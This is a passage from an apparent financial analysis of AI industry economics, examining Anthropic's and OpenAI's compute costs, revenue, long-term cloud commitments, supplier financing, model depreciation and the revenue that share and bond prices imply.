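The rent a cloud company collects should cover the cost of its data centres, about 26 to 36 cents a year per dollar of purchases. Payments from users should cover developers' costs as well, which brings the total to about 53 to 71 cents. A cloud company can collect enough rent even when users pay too little to cover the industry's costs, because developers pay part of their rent with money from investors.

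Neither test fits Microsoft's income from OpenAI neatly. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) notes that the $24.1 billion includes revenue-sharing payments, a cut of OpenAI's sales that Microsoft receives on top of rent. Microsoft doesn't disclose the split or the profit, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest known customer for AI computing pays enough to replace the chips it uses.

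### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the money developers spend on compute comes from the companies that sell it. Kshirsagar traces one loop that had formed by October 2025. Nvidia bought shares in OpenAI and promised to invest up to $100 billion more. OpenAI signed contracts worth $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. CoreWeave, in which Nvidia owned about 7%, bought at least 250,000 Nvidia GPUs for roughly $7.5 billion. Each buyer received chips or computing, but investment from the seller helped pay for them.

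He compares this with the telecom boom, when equipment makers lent customers money to buy their equipment. Lucent had $8.1 billion of such financing, equal to 24% of its revenue, and wrote off $3.5 billion when the customers failed. He puts Nvidia's investments and commitments at $110 billion, or 67% of a year's revenue.

That comparison is too harsh. The total includes $100 billion promised to OpenAI, which Nvidia meant to pay in stages over several years, so it shouldn't be compared with a single year's sales. Without it, the share is about 6%. Kshirsagar also writes that essentially all the money Nvidia put into CoreWeave came back as revenue, but his $3 billion figure for the stake is its market value, not what Nvidia paid. Even if Nvidia had paid that much, CoreWeave would have needed another $4.5 billion from lenders, customers and other shareholders to buy its GPUs.

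Defenders of these deals reply that suppliers have always financed their customers. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft manufacturers help airlines buy planes. The supplier understands the product and can resell it, and the customer repays the money with what it earns from using the product. On this view, the deals are harmless if the buyer earns enough from the goods, and Lucent's mistake was lending to firms that didn't.

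The reply is sound but limited, and Microsoft's case supports it. Microsoft invested a little over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and received $24.1 billion from it in the year to June 2026. Microsoft's investment can't explain that much revenue, though money from OpenAI's other investors might.

If a supplier buys shares in a developer instead of lending to it, the developer doesn't have to repay the money, so the supplier won't push it into bankruptcy over a missed payment. But if the developer fails, the supplier loses money on the shares and also loses the developer's orders.

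Gains and losses on shareholdings also make the suppliers' net profits hard to interpret. 凤凰网科技 reports that Alphabet recorded a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on its stakes in companies including Anthropic and SpaceX, and a loss of $8.7 billion in the third. Amazon's net income fell in the third quarter mainly because a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic a year earlier did not recur. Operating profit excludes these gains and losses, which are not revenue from chips.

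The loans and shares can keep chips in use for a few years. To pay for the next set, OpenAI and Anthropic have to collect more from their users than they spend on running and improving their models, or find investors who will keep covering the shortfall.

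## Do AI developers earn enough to pay for the computing they rent?

Anthropic now earns enough to pay for the compute it uses, but OpenAI does not. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic collected more from customers than its total cash spending, including compute. OpenAI appears to spend roughly two dollars for every dollar it collects.

The evidence on Anthropic is much better because the company had to publish a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and amendments followed on 2 and 10 November. The first amendment added third-quarter accounts, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Auditors check the full-year accounts in a prospectus, but the 2026 quarters are unaudited. Even the unaudited figures deserve more trust than a leak, because investors can sue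 a company over false figures in a prospectus.

### Anthropic's revenue and its compute bill

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

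The first-quarter figures are half-year totals minus second-quarter figures. Those totals include the $8.9 billion compute bill reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the third-quarter compute bill.

A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Revenue was still only 0.69 times compute cost in the last quarter of that year, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Revenue then grew much faster than compute cost because Anthropic had contracted for much of its compute in advance, and new customers used capacity it was already paying for.

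By the third quarter that capacity was no longer enough. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, about half its compute bill, and told investors that this costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals, without saying how much more. If short-term compute cost 50% more, buying all of it at the long-term price would have saved $1.7 billion and returned the ratio to 2.07, almost the same as in the spring.

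Price cuts mattered much less. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without these cuts and discounts, the ratio would have been about 1.78, so they explain roughly a sixth of the fall.

The ratio leaves out staff, sales and all other costs, which came to about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Before that charge, Anthropic needed about $1.57 of revenue per dollar of compute to break even. It got $1.72, so it made a profit on that basis, though a smaller one than a ratio near two suggests. On Anthropic's own adjusted measure, which also excludes pay in shares, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

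The ratio also combines two kinds of compute. Answering paying customers' requests cost $2.4 billion in the first half, or 15% of revenue, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That leaves at least $6.5 billion of the compute bill for other purposes, chiefly research and training new models. (Kahn puts research compute at $9.7 billion, but this is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs.)

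Anthropic's figures can be used to test the earlier assumption that half of what users pay is left for data centres. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute in the second quarter and 58% in the third. Kupperman's guess of 25% looks far too low for a developer growing this fast.

### An $80 billion loss that cost almost no cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, though its operating loss was $0.7 billion. Nearly all the difference came from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

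Suppose an investor lends $10 on a note that converts into one share, and the share is worth $10. If the share price rises to $50, the note is worth $50. Anthropic's accounts carry the notes at their current value, so the company would record a $40 loss. It would owe no extra cash. When the investor converts, the company issues one share and the debt disappears.

The rise in Anthropic's value therefore produced the loss. The other shareholders do lose, because the noteholders get a larger part of the company than $10 would now buy, but this doesn't affect whether Anthropic can pay for the computing it rents. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the notes had, in effect, already converted. The same kind of charge explains most of the $23.3 billion net loss that Nolan reports for the third quarter.

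Cash flow is a better guide. In the first half, Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion, and it spent $482 million on equipment and other assets, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Its adjusted operating profit was only $1.62 billion, so more than half of the operating cash flow came from elsewhere, probably from interest on its large cash balance and from the timing of payments, which can reverse. Anthropic spends little on equipment because it chooses to rent computing, so the cost of chips is part of its compute bill.

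### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Press reports of Anthropic's future compute purchases range from $475 billion to $901 billion. They mostly count different contracts.

| Reported total | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts, with SpaceX at its maximum |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026–27, plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028–31 |
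| $630 billion | Tully | Seven service contracts and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, in the 2 November amendment |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, in the 10 November amendment |

The best figure for Anthropic's compute commitments is the $900.9 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), because it is the latest and includes leases. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) and the other early reports used the first version of the prospectus, which gave no overall total. Google's extra capacity for 2028–31 may add to the $900.9 billion, since Anthropic left it out of its table of obligations.

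Anthropic can't easily get out of most of this. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion that either side may be able to end or that depends on a supplier first getting finance, buildings or approvals. That leaves roughly $685 billion, or about three quarters of the total. Tully found a similar share, 70% of the $630 billion he counted.

The three largest cloud companies hold the clearest promises:

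| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays any shortfall if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract; pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |

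Spread evenly, these come to about $34 billion a year by Sean's arithmetic. Anthropic has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the building and power and Anthropic leases the chips itself for five years. The rent totals $125.2 billion before interest. As with the TPU racks it leases from the lenders' vehicle, Anthropic bears the loss if market rents fall. Leasing may also make the ratio of revenue to compute cost look better than it would if Anthropic rented from a cloud company. If accountants treat part of the rent as interest, that part will appear below operating profit, whereas a cloud company's bill counts in full as an operating cost.

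Anthropic's customers have promised far less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their use or leave at short notice. In June its backlog was $10.8 billion, less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

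Current customers are not leaving. In September, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. More than 11,900 customers had each spent over $100,000 in the past year, up from 950 a year before. But customers who have no contract can also reduce their spending without breaking an agreement.

### The next year and the years after it

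Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute in the twelve months to September 2027, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue ($67.8 billion). If its other costs stayed at $5.7 billion a quarter, it would need about $93 billion in revenue over the year to cover both, which requires growth of about 13% a quarter. If its other costs rose in step with revenue, it would need growth of about 19% a quarter. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, so growth could slow a lot and Anthropic could still pay. These growth rates cover only compute it has already ordered, and it will almost certainly order more.

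Anthropic expects its compute bill to grow, totaling $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and averaging about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. Maintaining the first half's average of $1.82 of revenue per dollar of compute would require about $213 billion of revenue a year, three times the third quarter's pace.

The remaining $449 billion averages only about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045. Supplying compute will cost more than that, because the five-year chip leases will have ended and Anthropic will have to sign new ones. The published total therefore includes long obligations for some sites but not the replacement chips that will fill them.

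### SpaceX's 90-day exit

SpaceX rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic under several agreements that the two companies signed and revised between May and October 2026. The agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The full capacity should arrive in December and cost about $3.1 billion a month, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). After an initial period, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

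According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's deal with SpaceX was worth $1.25 billion a month in June, and either side could give notice from about August. By October, the terms had changed so that neither side could give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other. Anthropic could therefore leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

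The $120.5 billion is therefore an upper limit, and Kahn's $475 billion is not a reliable minimum. The $900.9 billion probably includes only the months that neither side can cancel. Cape Fear Advisors expects $45.8 billion of longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion of conditional ones to fall due by September 2027. Subtracting both from the $69.8 billion that Anthropic reported for the year in its first amendment leaves about $20 billion, or six months of SpaceX's full bill.

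At full delivery, SpaceX will charge Anthropic $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter. If SpaceX supplied all $5.0 billion of that quarter's short-term compute, the total bill would rise to about $14.2 billion with no other additions. Anthropic would then need about $24 billion in quarterly revenue, 44% more than in the third quarter, to keep its ratio of revenue to compute costs at 1.72.

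Anthropic pays SpaceX a high price for compute, but the three-month notice period protects it if demand for AI weakens. It could drop $37 billion a year of costs in a few months, while the bills from Google and Amazon would continue. It could also renegotiate if market rents fall. SpaceX reportedly offered rent cuts on small clusters in late November, which suggests that this option may matter soon. In a shortage, however, SpaceX could give notice and rent the chips to someone else. Cape Fear Advisors notes that much of the replacement capacity arrives later and depends on suppliers who have yet to raise the money.

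### OpenAI, from the outside

OpenAI is still private and does not publish accounts. According to press reports, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion in early December 2026 and had been flat for two months. The same reports put its expected cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds its income, at about $45 billion.

If both figures describe the same year, OpenAI spends about $95 billion and its customers cover about 53% of that. The true share is probably lower, because annualised revenue extends the latest level over twelve months and OpenAI earned less earlier in the year. If it actually collected $35 billion, customers covered about 44% of its spending.

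Leaked figures need more careful reading than those in a prospectus, because outsiders don't know exactly what they include. Annualised revenue might be the last calendar month's revenue times twelve, which would make a 30-day month look 3% worse than a 31-day month with the same daily sales and could hide a slight rise. It might or might not include the share of sales that OpenAI pays Microsoft. The reported cash burn could include deposits on data centres that will open in 2028, which would make the current business look worse than it is. The people who leak the figures may also have an interest in a share sale by the company or by a rival.

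Microsoft's accounts offer a partial check on the leaks. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, which is about 80% of OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $12.5 billion, assuming $50 billion a year. The payment includes Microsoft's cut of sales but excludes what OpenAI pays to rent from other cloud companies. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on all its compute in the same quarter. Public filings therefore support the leaks' broad claim that OpenAI's compute bill is too large for its revenue, but they don't confirm the exact size of the gap.

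Two months of flat revenue don't prove that demand has stopped growing. Anthropic's growth also slowed over the summer, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that AI use dips in the third quarter, though such a dip would not explain a flat autumn. Flat revenue is more dangerous for OpenAI than for most companies because it has promised Microsoft alone $250 billion. If OpenAI were burning $45 billion a year, it would use up $100 billion of new investment in a little over two years.

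### Models need replacing too

A developer also has to keep replacing its models. A model loses value when customers switch to a better one, even though it still works as well as it did when it was released.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly this happens. Its usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to almost every company's models and switch between them by changing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the number of tokens each model handled per week from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's web pages and from its data service. They then estimated revenue by multiplying each version's tokens by its list price. Prices, release dates and test scores came from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The combined data cover 138 weeks up to October 2026.

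The paper treats each model version as a separate asset because its abilities are fixed at release. It compares each version's weekly share of all spending on OpenRouter with its share four weeks after launch, when customers had had time to adopt it. It follows 176 versions for at least six months. Of these, 62 were among the most capable tenth of models on sale when they were released.

The median leading version lost half its share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty, and had about 4% left after a year. A second method, which estimates the average weekly decline from each version's own history, gives a half-life of ten weeks.

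Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how interchangeable customers consider its versions. Price competition explained almost none of the loss. How quickly a version loses share also depends on the type of work. In programming, which accounts for half of the classified use, a leading version's share halves in nine weeks. In role-play this takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline at all.

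These are shares of a market that has grown very fast, so a version's revenue falls much less than its share does. OpenRouter's revenue rose about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year.

| Measure, after one year | Change for the median leading version |
|---|---|
| Share of OpenRouter's revenue | 96% lower |
| Revenue on OpenRouter, if still on sale | 8% lower, or 39% lower with a different definition of "leading" |
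| Revenue if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' sales | 67–78% lower |

The last row is probably the best guide for a large developer, since OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than large developers' revenue. But that row's result still depends on rapid growth. If a version's share falls by 7% a week in a market that stays the same size, it earns about 14 times its early weekly revenue over its lifetime. If the market instead grows twelvefold a year, it earns about 36 times that weekly revenue in the 16 months that developers typically keep a version on sale. So if the market stopped growing, each new model would earn about 60% less over its lifetime but cost the same to train.

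OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because most are software developers who chose the service for how easily it lets them switch models. The data leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have tested a model thoroughly in their own systems to switch more slowly, and chatbot users to switch faster, because a chatbot's owner usually moves all its users to the new model at once. Twelve weeks is therefore a fair estimate for customers who can easily leave, but too short for many corporate contracts.

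Zhang and colleagues also distinguish a model version from the know-how that a developer carries into the next one. The know-how loses roughly 40–50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a version. Nobody outside the companies knows how development spending divides between the two. If most of it goes to versions, a developer has to spend nearly the same amount again every year to stay where it is.

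Research spending doesn't distort profits the way chip spending does, because companies generally record research as a cost when they do it instead of spreading it over several years. Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute cost already includes the cost of replacing its models. In the first half, revenue was nearly seven times what it cost to serve customers, and most of the surplus went back into research and training. Stopping that work would raise profits sharply for a few months, until customers started leaving for newer models.

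### Cheaper tokens, far more of them

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 70% a year. At that rate, a developer whose models never improved would have to more than triple the amount it sells each year to keep its revenue steady.

Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model. Developers of private models changed a list price in fewer than 5% of the months in the data. The decline comes from new models that do more for the same money, or the same for less. A developer that keeps up can therefore hold its prices fairly steady, while one that falls behind loses customers, as the twelve-week figure shows. Cheap open models also put downward pressure on prices.

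So far, use has grown much faster than prices have fallen. The marketplace OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026. Much of this growth reflects OpenRouter's own popularity and the arrival of AI agents, which use many tokens on one task, but Zhang and colleagues found that its volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports across its products. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts reduced its revenue by $600 million, while higher use added roughly $6 billion.

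Fixed compute bills would make falling token prices harder to absorb. Better software and more efficient models let each chip do more work, which lowers the cost of producing a token. But the rent on a five-year lease stays fixed, so a developer loses money on the lease if prices fall faster than it can increase its chips' output. Anthropic told investors that lower token prices were a risk to its margins. It also expects its growth to slow.

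### How much customers pay and how much investors pay

Customer revenue and investors' money are mixed in a developer's accounts, so dividing the compute bill between customers and investors requires an assumption. The simplest is that customers pay the same share of every cost and investors pay the rest.

| Yearly rate, late 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $68 billion | $50 billion |
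| Cash costs | About $58 billion | About $95 billion |
| Compute | $39 billion | $40–75 billion (assumed) |
| Share of costs that customers cover | All | About half |
| Share that investors cover | None | About half |

Customers cover roughly 70% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute bill, and investors cover the rest. The customers' share ranges from about 69% to 76% because OpenAI's compute bill is a guess, with what it pays Microsoft as the low end. The share could be as low as 65% if OpenAI collected only $35 billion over the year. Anthropic's cash costs in this calculation exclude pay in shares and the charity scheme. Smaller developers probably depend more on investors. Some of what counts as customers' money comes from cloud companies that also own shares in Anthropic and sell it compute.

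A year earlier, revenue covered much less of the cost of compute. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute alone. Even so, Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money in its history, since it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

Anthropic holds the rest as a reserve against bills it has already agreed to pay. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit. In November it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), raising up to $93.5 billion before fees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its commitments around a pessimistic forecast, close to the worst tenth of outcomes, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

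A rough test is to suppose that Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter level and its other costs don't change. It would run short by about $26 billion in the year to September 2027 and by about $72 billion in each year after that. The cash it held in September and the money from the share sale would cover the shortfall until about the middle of 2030. By then its first five-year chip leases would be close to ending, and it would have no cash left to put towards new ones.

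## What do share and bond prices assume about future revenue?

Anthropic's share price is the clearest guide to what investors expect from AI revenue, because the company sells little else and has earned very little profit. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, above the $70–78 range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

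快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share price had fallen to $73.85 by 25 November and closed at a record $121.04 on 3 December, a rise of 64% in six trading days. It attributes the rise to the small number of shares free to trade and a policy announcement on encryption, neither of which concerns revenue. Anthropic sold only about 6% of its shares to the public, and by early December traders had bought and sold twice that number. 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* reports that Anthropic will also join the Nasdaq-100 share index on 21 December. Funds that copy the index will have to buy its shares.

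Anthropic sold a further $26.0 billion of shares privately at $83 each to seven companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. These four supply Anthropic with chips or computing, directly or through others, so part of their return may come from its orders rather than from the shares.

On 3 December, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put Anthropic's market value at $1.57 trillion with the shares at about $119, while ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at nearly $2.2 trillion with the shares at about $122. The lower figure implies 13 billion shares and the higher one 18 billion, probably because the higher count includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Today's buyers will have to share future profits with those people, so the calculations here use 18 billion.

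### The revenue behind a $120 share

The shares were worth about $120 on 4 December, which makes the whole company worth roughly $2.16 trillion. Suppose a buyer wants 10% a year for ten years and Anthropic pays no dividends. The company must then be worth $5.6 trillion in 2036. If investors at that point pay 25 times after-tax profit, which is generous for a mature company, it must earn $224 billion a year. The revenue needed is:

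market value × (1 + r)^n ÷ (profit multiple × after-tax margin)

At the operating margin of a little over 27% that the valuation specialist Aswath Damodaran expects, less 21% tax, Anthropic would need revenue of about $1.05 trillion in 2036. That is 15 times its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year and requires growth of 31–32% a year for ten years.

| Yearly revenue growth to 2036 | Revenue in 2036 | Operating margin needed for a 10% return | Buyer's yearly return at a 27% margin |
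|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $420 billion | 67% | 0.4% |
| 25% | $630 billion | 45% | 4.6% |
| 30% | $940 billion | 30% | 8.8% |
| 35% | $1,370 billion | 21% | 12.9% |
| 40% | $1,970 billion | 14% | 17.1% |

Anthropic grew 47% in its latest quarter, so growth of 30% a year looks modest by comparison. If its revenue tripled in the next year, growth of 20% a year would be enough for the following nine years. However, revenue of $1.05 trillion would be well over half of the $1.8 trillion that Bain thinks all of today's consumer and business markets for AI could supply in 2031, and Anthropic has strong competitors.

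The result is sensitive to the other inputs. With a multiple of 15, the revenue needed rises from $1.05 trillion to $1.75 trillion. If Anthropic issues 2% more shares each year to pay its staff, the requirement rises by about a fifth. Its cash, about $250 billion after the share sales, would lower the requirement by 12% if the business didn't need it, but Anthropic will probably need much of it for compute. At the 25 November low, the same method gives $650 billion, and six trading days is too short a time for reasonable forecasts of 2036 to have changed that much.

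Damodaran's own valuation is lower. Zhitong Finance reported in October that he valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion. According to the report, he expected revenue near $1 trillion by 2036, with $1.5 trillion in his best case and $200 billion in his worst. The simple method above would value a company with $1 trillion of revenue at about $2.1 trillion. His figure is presumably lower because he allows for the capital needed for growth and the chance of failure. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) notes that Anthropic's five largest customers supply a quarter of its revenue, and that the company will have to keep renewing its compute.

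PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) tested an older and much lower valuation, the $965 billion at which Anthropic raised money in May. To justify it, Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue by 2030, or growth of 50–60% a year from today's level, and a gross margin of 40–50%. PitchBook estimated the margin at about 44% in the second quarter, and thought that a margin below 35% would reduce the company's value by 70–81%. The drop is so large because research, sales and staff are paid out of the gross margin, and a small fall in the margin can remove most of the profit left after those expenses.

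The most sceptical valuation comes from the research firm New Constructs. Dina (2026), in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*, reports the firm's view that a price of $2 trillion requires twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 and that Anthropic may be worth $144 billion. The first claim is close to the arithmetic above, since Nvidia earned about $120 billion in its financial year to January 2026, and twice that is $240 billion. The second depends on how fast Anthropic's growth slows, an assumption on which all these estimates differ. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, argues that valuing such a young company is hopeless because the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. That is a fair objection to estimating a single true value, but a weaker one to working backwards from a price to what the company must achieve to justify it.

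### Microsoft and Nvidia need much less

An investor who wants a 10% annual return would pay ten times annual profit for a company whose profit never grew. Comparing that amount with the company's market value gives a rough idea of how much of its share price depends on its existing business.

| | Market value | After-tax profit, yearly | Value if profit never grew | Share of market value | Profit needed in 2036 |
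|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 December | $2.16 trillion | $8 billion | $80 billion | 4% | $224 billion |
| Microsoft, 19 November | $3.8 trillion | $120 billion | $1.2 trillion | 32% | $394 billion |
| Nvidia, 19 November | $3.6 trillion | $120 billion | $1.2 trillion | 33% | $373 billion |

The profit figures are approximate. Anthropic's is its adjusted third-quarter operating profit, annualized and less tax, and it excludes the cost of paying staff in shares. Microsoft's assumes that a third of its revenue, which is running at about $365 billion a year, is profit. Nvidia's is nearly a year old, and its profit has probably grown since, so the last row makes its shares look more expensive than they are.

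To justify their valuations, Microsoft and Nvidia have to roughly triple their profits in ten years. That is growth of about 12% a year, or less once dividends and share buybacks are counted. Anthropic has to multiply its profit 28-fold. A disappointing decade for AI would hurt Microsoft's shareholders, but they would still own a very profitable software company.

### How investors took the autumn's news

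| Company | Fall in share price | News about AI spending or revenue | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 22 October | 7% | Higher minimum spending for 2026, no forecast for 2027 | A large legal charge, and a new class of shares that could dilute existing holders |
| Alphabet, 29 October | 12.6% | Cash outflow of $9.1 billion in the quarter | Weak advertising sales, a European fine, losses on shareholdings |
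| Amazon, late October | Nearly 7% at one point, after hours | Cash outflow, and much higher spending to come in 2027 | A cautious forecast for the holiday season |
| Nvidia, 4 December | 8% | Reports of flat revenue at OpenAI | A Senate hearing and a late quarterly filing |
| CoreWeave, 4 December | 12.2% | The same reports | Nvidia's troubles and a fall across the market |

Alphabet's shares had their largest one-day fall ever, Yicai reports, the day after Google Cloud announced that its revenue had doubled. The one-off European fine was tiny compared with the hundreds of billions that shareholders lost. Investors must therefore have become more pessimistic about later years, either because advertising looked weaker or because they expect the spending to go on longer, but the share price alone isn't enough to tell which.

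Meta is a clearer case, because its shares fell even though its revenue and adjusted earnings, which exclude the legal charge, beat Wall Street's forecasts. Phillips reads this as a sign of growing doubt about data-centre spending. The timing supports him, since investors responded well in the same weeks to results from Microsoft, which had cash left over and faster cloud growth.

OpenAI has had a harder time with private investors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays press reports that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after cutting both the amount and the valuation. Its annualised revenue of $50 billion has not grown for two months and is about 20% below its own target. It most recently sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private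 Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). By the method used for Anthropic, justifying that valuation would take revenue of about $610 billion in 2036, which means growth of 28% a year.

Other things are putting buyers off. Early testers disliked OpenAI's newest model, Google and Amazon have released well-received rivals, and investors who want shares in an AI developer can now buy Anthropic's on the stock market. But a person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at its expected rate of spending.

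The report on OpenAI's revenue came out on 4 December, the day after senators questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips smuggled into China. *Nvidia Stock Slaughtered After Jensen Huang’s Disastrous Testimony* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that Nvidia was reportedly delaying its quarterly filing, which investors tend to treat as a warning. Because these events came so close together, nobody can say how much of Nvidia's fall was due to concerns about demand for AI.

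CoreWeave buys from Nvidia and supplies OpenAI, so its shares had two reasons to fall. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026) reports that Oracle, which like CoreWeave is heavily indebted and rents computing capacity to OpenAI, lost 9.4%, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 1.5%. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat. Investors seem to have been more convinced that OpenAI was losing ground to rivals than that people were losing interest in AI. That would be bad for CoreWeave and Oracle and fairly good for Anthropic.

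### What lenders need

Lenders need much less future revenue than shareholders do, because they receive only interest and principal however well the borrower does. They mainly care whether revenue will be high enough to repay them. The spread is the extra interest they ask for over what a safe borrower pays.

The loan that pays for Anthropic's TPU racks gives a rare direct measure of how likely lenders think Anthropic is to fail. Lenders with Broadcom's guarantee accepted 5.75% interest, and those without it, who are repaid last, accepted 8.5%. If the unguaranteed lenders would lose everything if Anthropic failed, and cared only about their average return, they would accept the higher rate as long as the chance of failure was below about 2.5% a year, or 12% over the loan's five years. If they would recover half their money, the limits would be 5% and 23%. Their real estimate is probably lower,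 because they also want to be paid for bearing the risk.

A chance of failure in that range is not reassuring. It is consistent with Anthropic's credit rating, which Damodaran gives as BB+, one step below the grade that cautious funds require. Still, lenders can think failure unlikely without believing in $1 trillion of revenue, because Anthropic could pay its bills into 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing.

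CoreWeave's lenders, by contrast, are counting on other lenders to replace them. *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026) reports third-quarter interest of $846 million, more than double the company's adjusted operating income of $379 million. Interest took 23% of revenue, the same share as a year earlier, although revenue had grown by 168%. Almost $11 billion of debt falls due in 2027, compared with expected revenue of $13.0–13.3 billion for the whole of 2026, and CoreWeave can't repay the debt from operations. Its shares fell 12% on 20 November, when Nvidia's interim chief executive promised a "very strong look" at how Nvidia finances its customers.

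### Three reasons to own the shares

People buy these shares for the money the companies already make, for expected growth, or as a bet that AI will become far more capable. Chip replacement costs matter differently depending on the reason for buying.

Existing profit supports about a third of Microsoft's share price. Chip replacement costs threaten that profit only modestly, since much of it comes from office software and older cloud services. If chips need replacing sooner than Microsoft assumes in its accounts, profit shrinks but the business survives. Anthropic has hardly any existing profit to support its price.

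Share prices that depend on expected growth are the most exposed to shorter chip lives. Suppose that in 2036 Anthropic spends 50% of its revenue on compute and 23% on everything else, which leaves the 27% margin. The earlier hyperscaler estimates imply that a data centre costs about 35% more a year if its chips last three years instead of five. If landlords passed the whole increase on to Anthropic, compute would take 68% of revenue and the margin would fall to about 9%. The same revenue would then support roughly a third of the share price. For today's buyer to earn 10% a year, Anthropic's revenue would have to reach about $3 trillion.

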